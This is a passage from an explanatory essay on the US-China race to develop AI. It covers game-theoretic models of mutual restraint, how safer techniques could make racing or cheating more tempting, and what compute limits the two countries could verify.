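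That argument is stronger against stopping early than against going slowly. Suppose researchers can learn to control a new generation of AI only by studying it. If a race produces a new generation every six months, they have six months to study each one before a more dangerous one arrives. If a speed limit doubles the interval, they have a year to study each system and use it as a research assistant. The extra time is most useful when systems are capable enough for researchers to learn from them but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

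Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether racing serves a country's own interests. They describe the view of racing's supporters as a game in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. They reject this view partly because racing is so risky. Their numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but treating them as amounts can illustrate how a safety technique might end mutual restraint. If racing carries a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing, racing alone is worth 2.8, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so each country will hold back if it expects the other to. If a technique cuts the chance to 20%, racing alone is worth 3.2, and each country does better by racing even if it expects the other to hold back.

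### What the United States and China could verify

A cap that bound only American companies would leave their Chinese rivals free to go faster, so a lasting limit would probably have to cover both countries. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country can build or lets either one inspect the other.

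The two governments could still reduce the risk by building trust, since restraint in Stafford's model depends on what each state expects of the other. Regular accident reports might also help them agree on how dangerous the technology is. But neither could be sure the other was holding back without a way to check.

Large data centres are probably the easiest thing to check, because they need a lot of equipment and electricity. Stafford and Trager also expect that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that a rival could see. Checking how a country uses its data centres would be much harder. To enforce Gan's common rule, for example, inspectors would have to know how much computing power went to capability research, and finding out could expose commercial or military secrets. It is also hard to find a case in which major powers gave up a powerful military technology without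 a ready substitute.

Stafford and Trager find that a pact can sometimes survive even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard has little reason to cheat if transformative AI is probably many advances away, or if accidents are likely or severe. A safety technique that made accidents rarer would therefore make cheating more tempting. Suppose a country gains 10 if it cheats undetected, but loses 30 if it is caught, because the race starts again. It will comply if the chance of detection is above 25%. If a technique makes the race less dangerous, so that the country loses only 10 when the race restarts, the chance of detection has to be above 50%.

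The two governments may find it easiest to begin by exchanging safety methods, as American and Chinese nuclear laboratories did with security techniques in the 1990s. If both countries are already developing AI as fast as they can, the exchange would reduce the risk even without a limit. If fear of an accident is holding either of them back, they would be safer agreeing on a limit first and then sharing the methods in stages. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader hands over one advance at a time, so it can stop if it discovers that the laggard has resumed its research.
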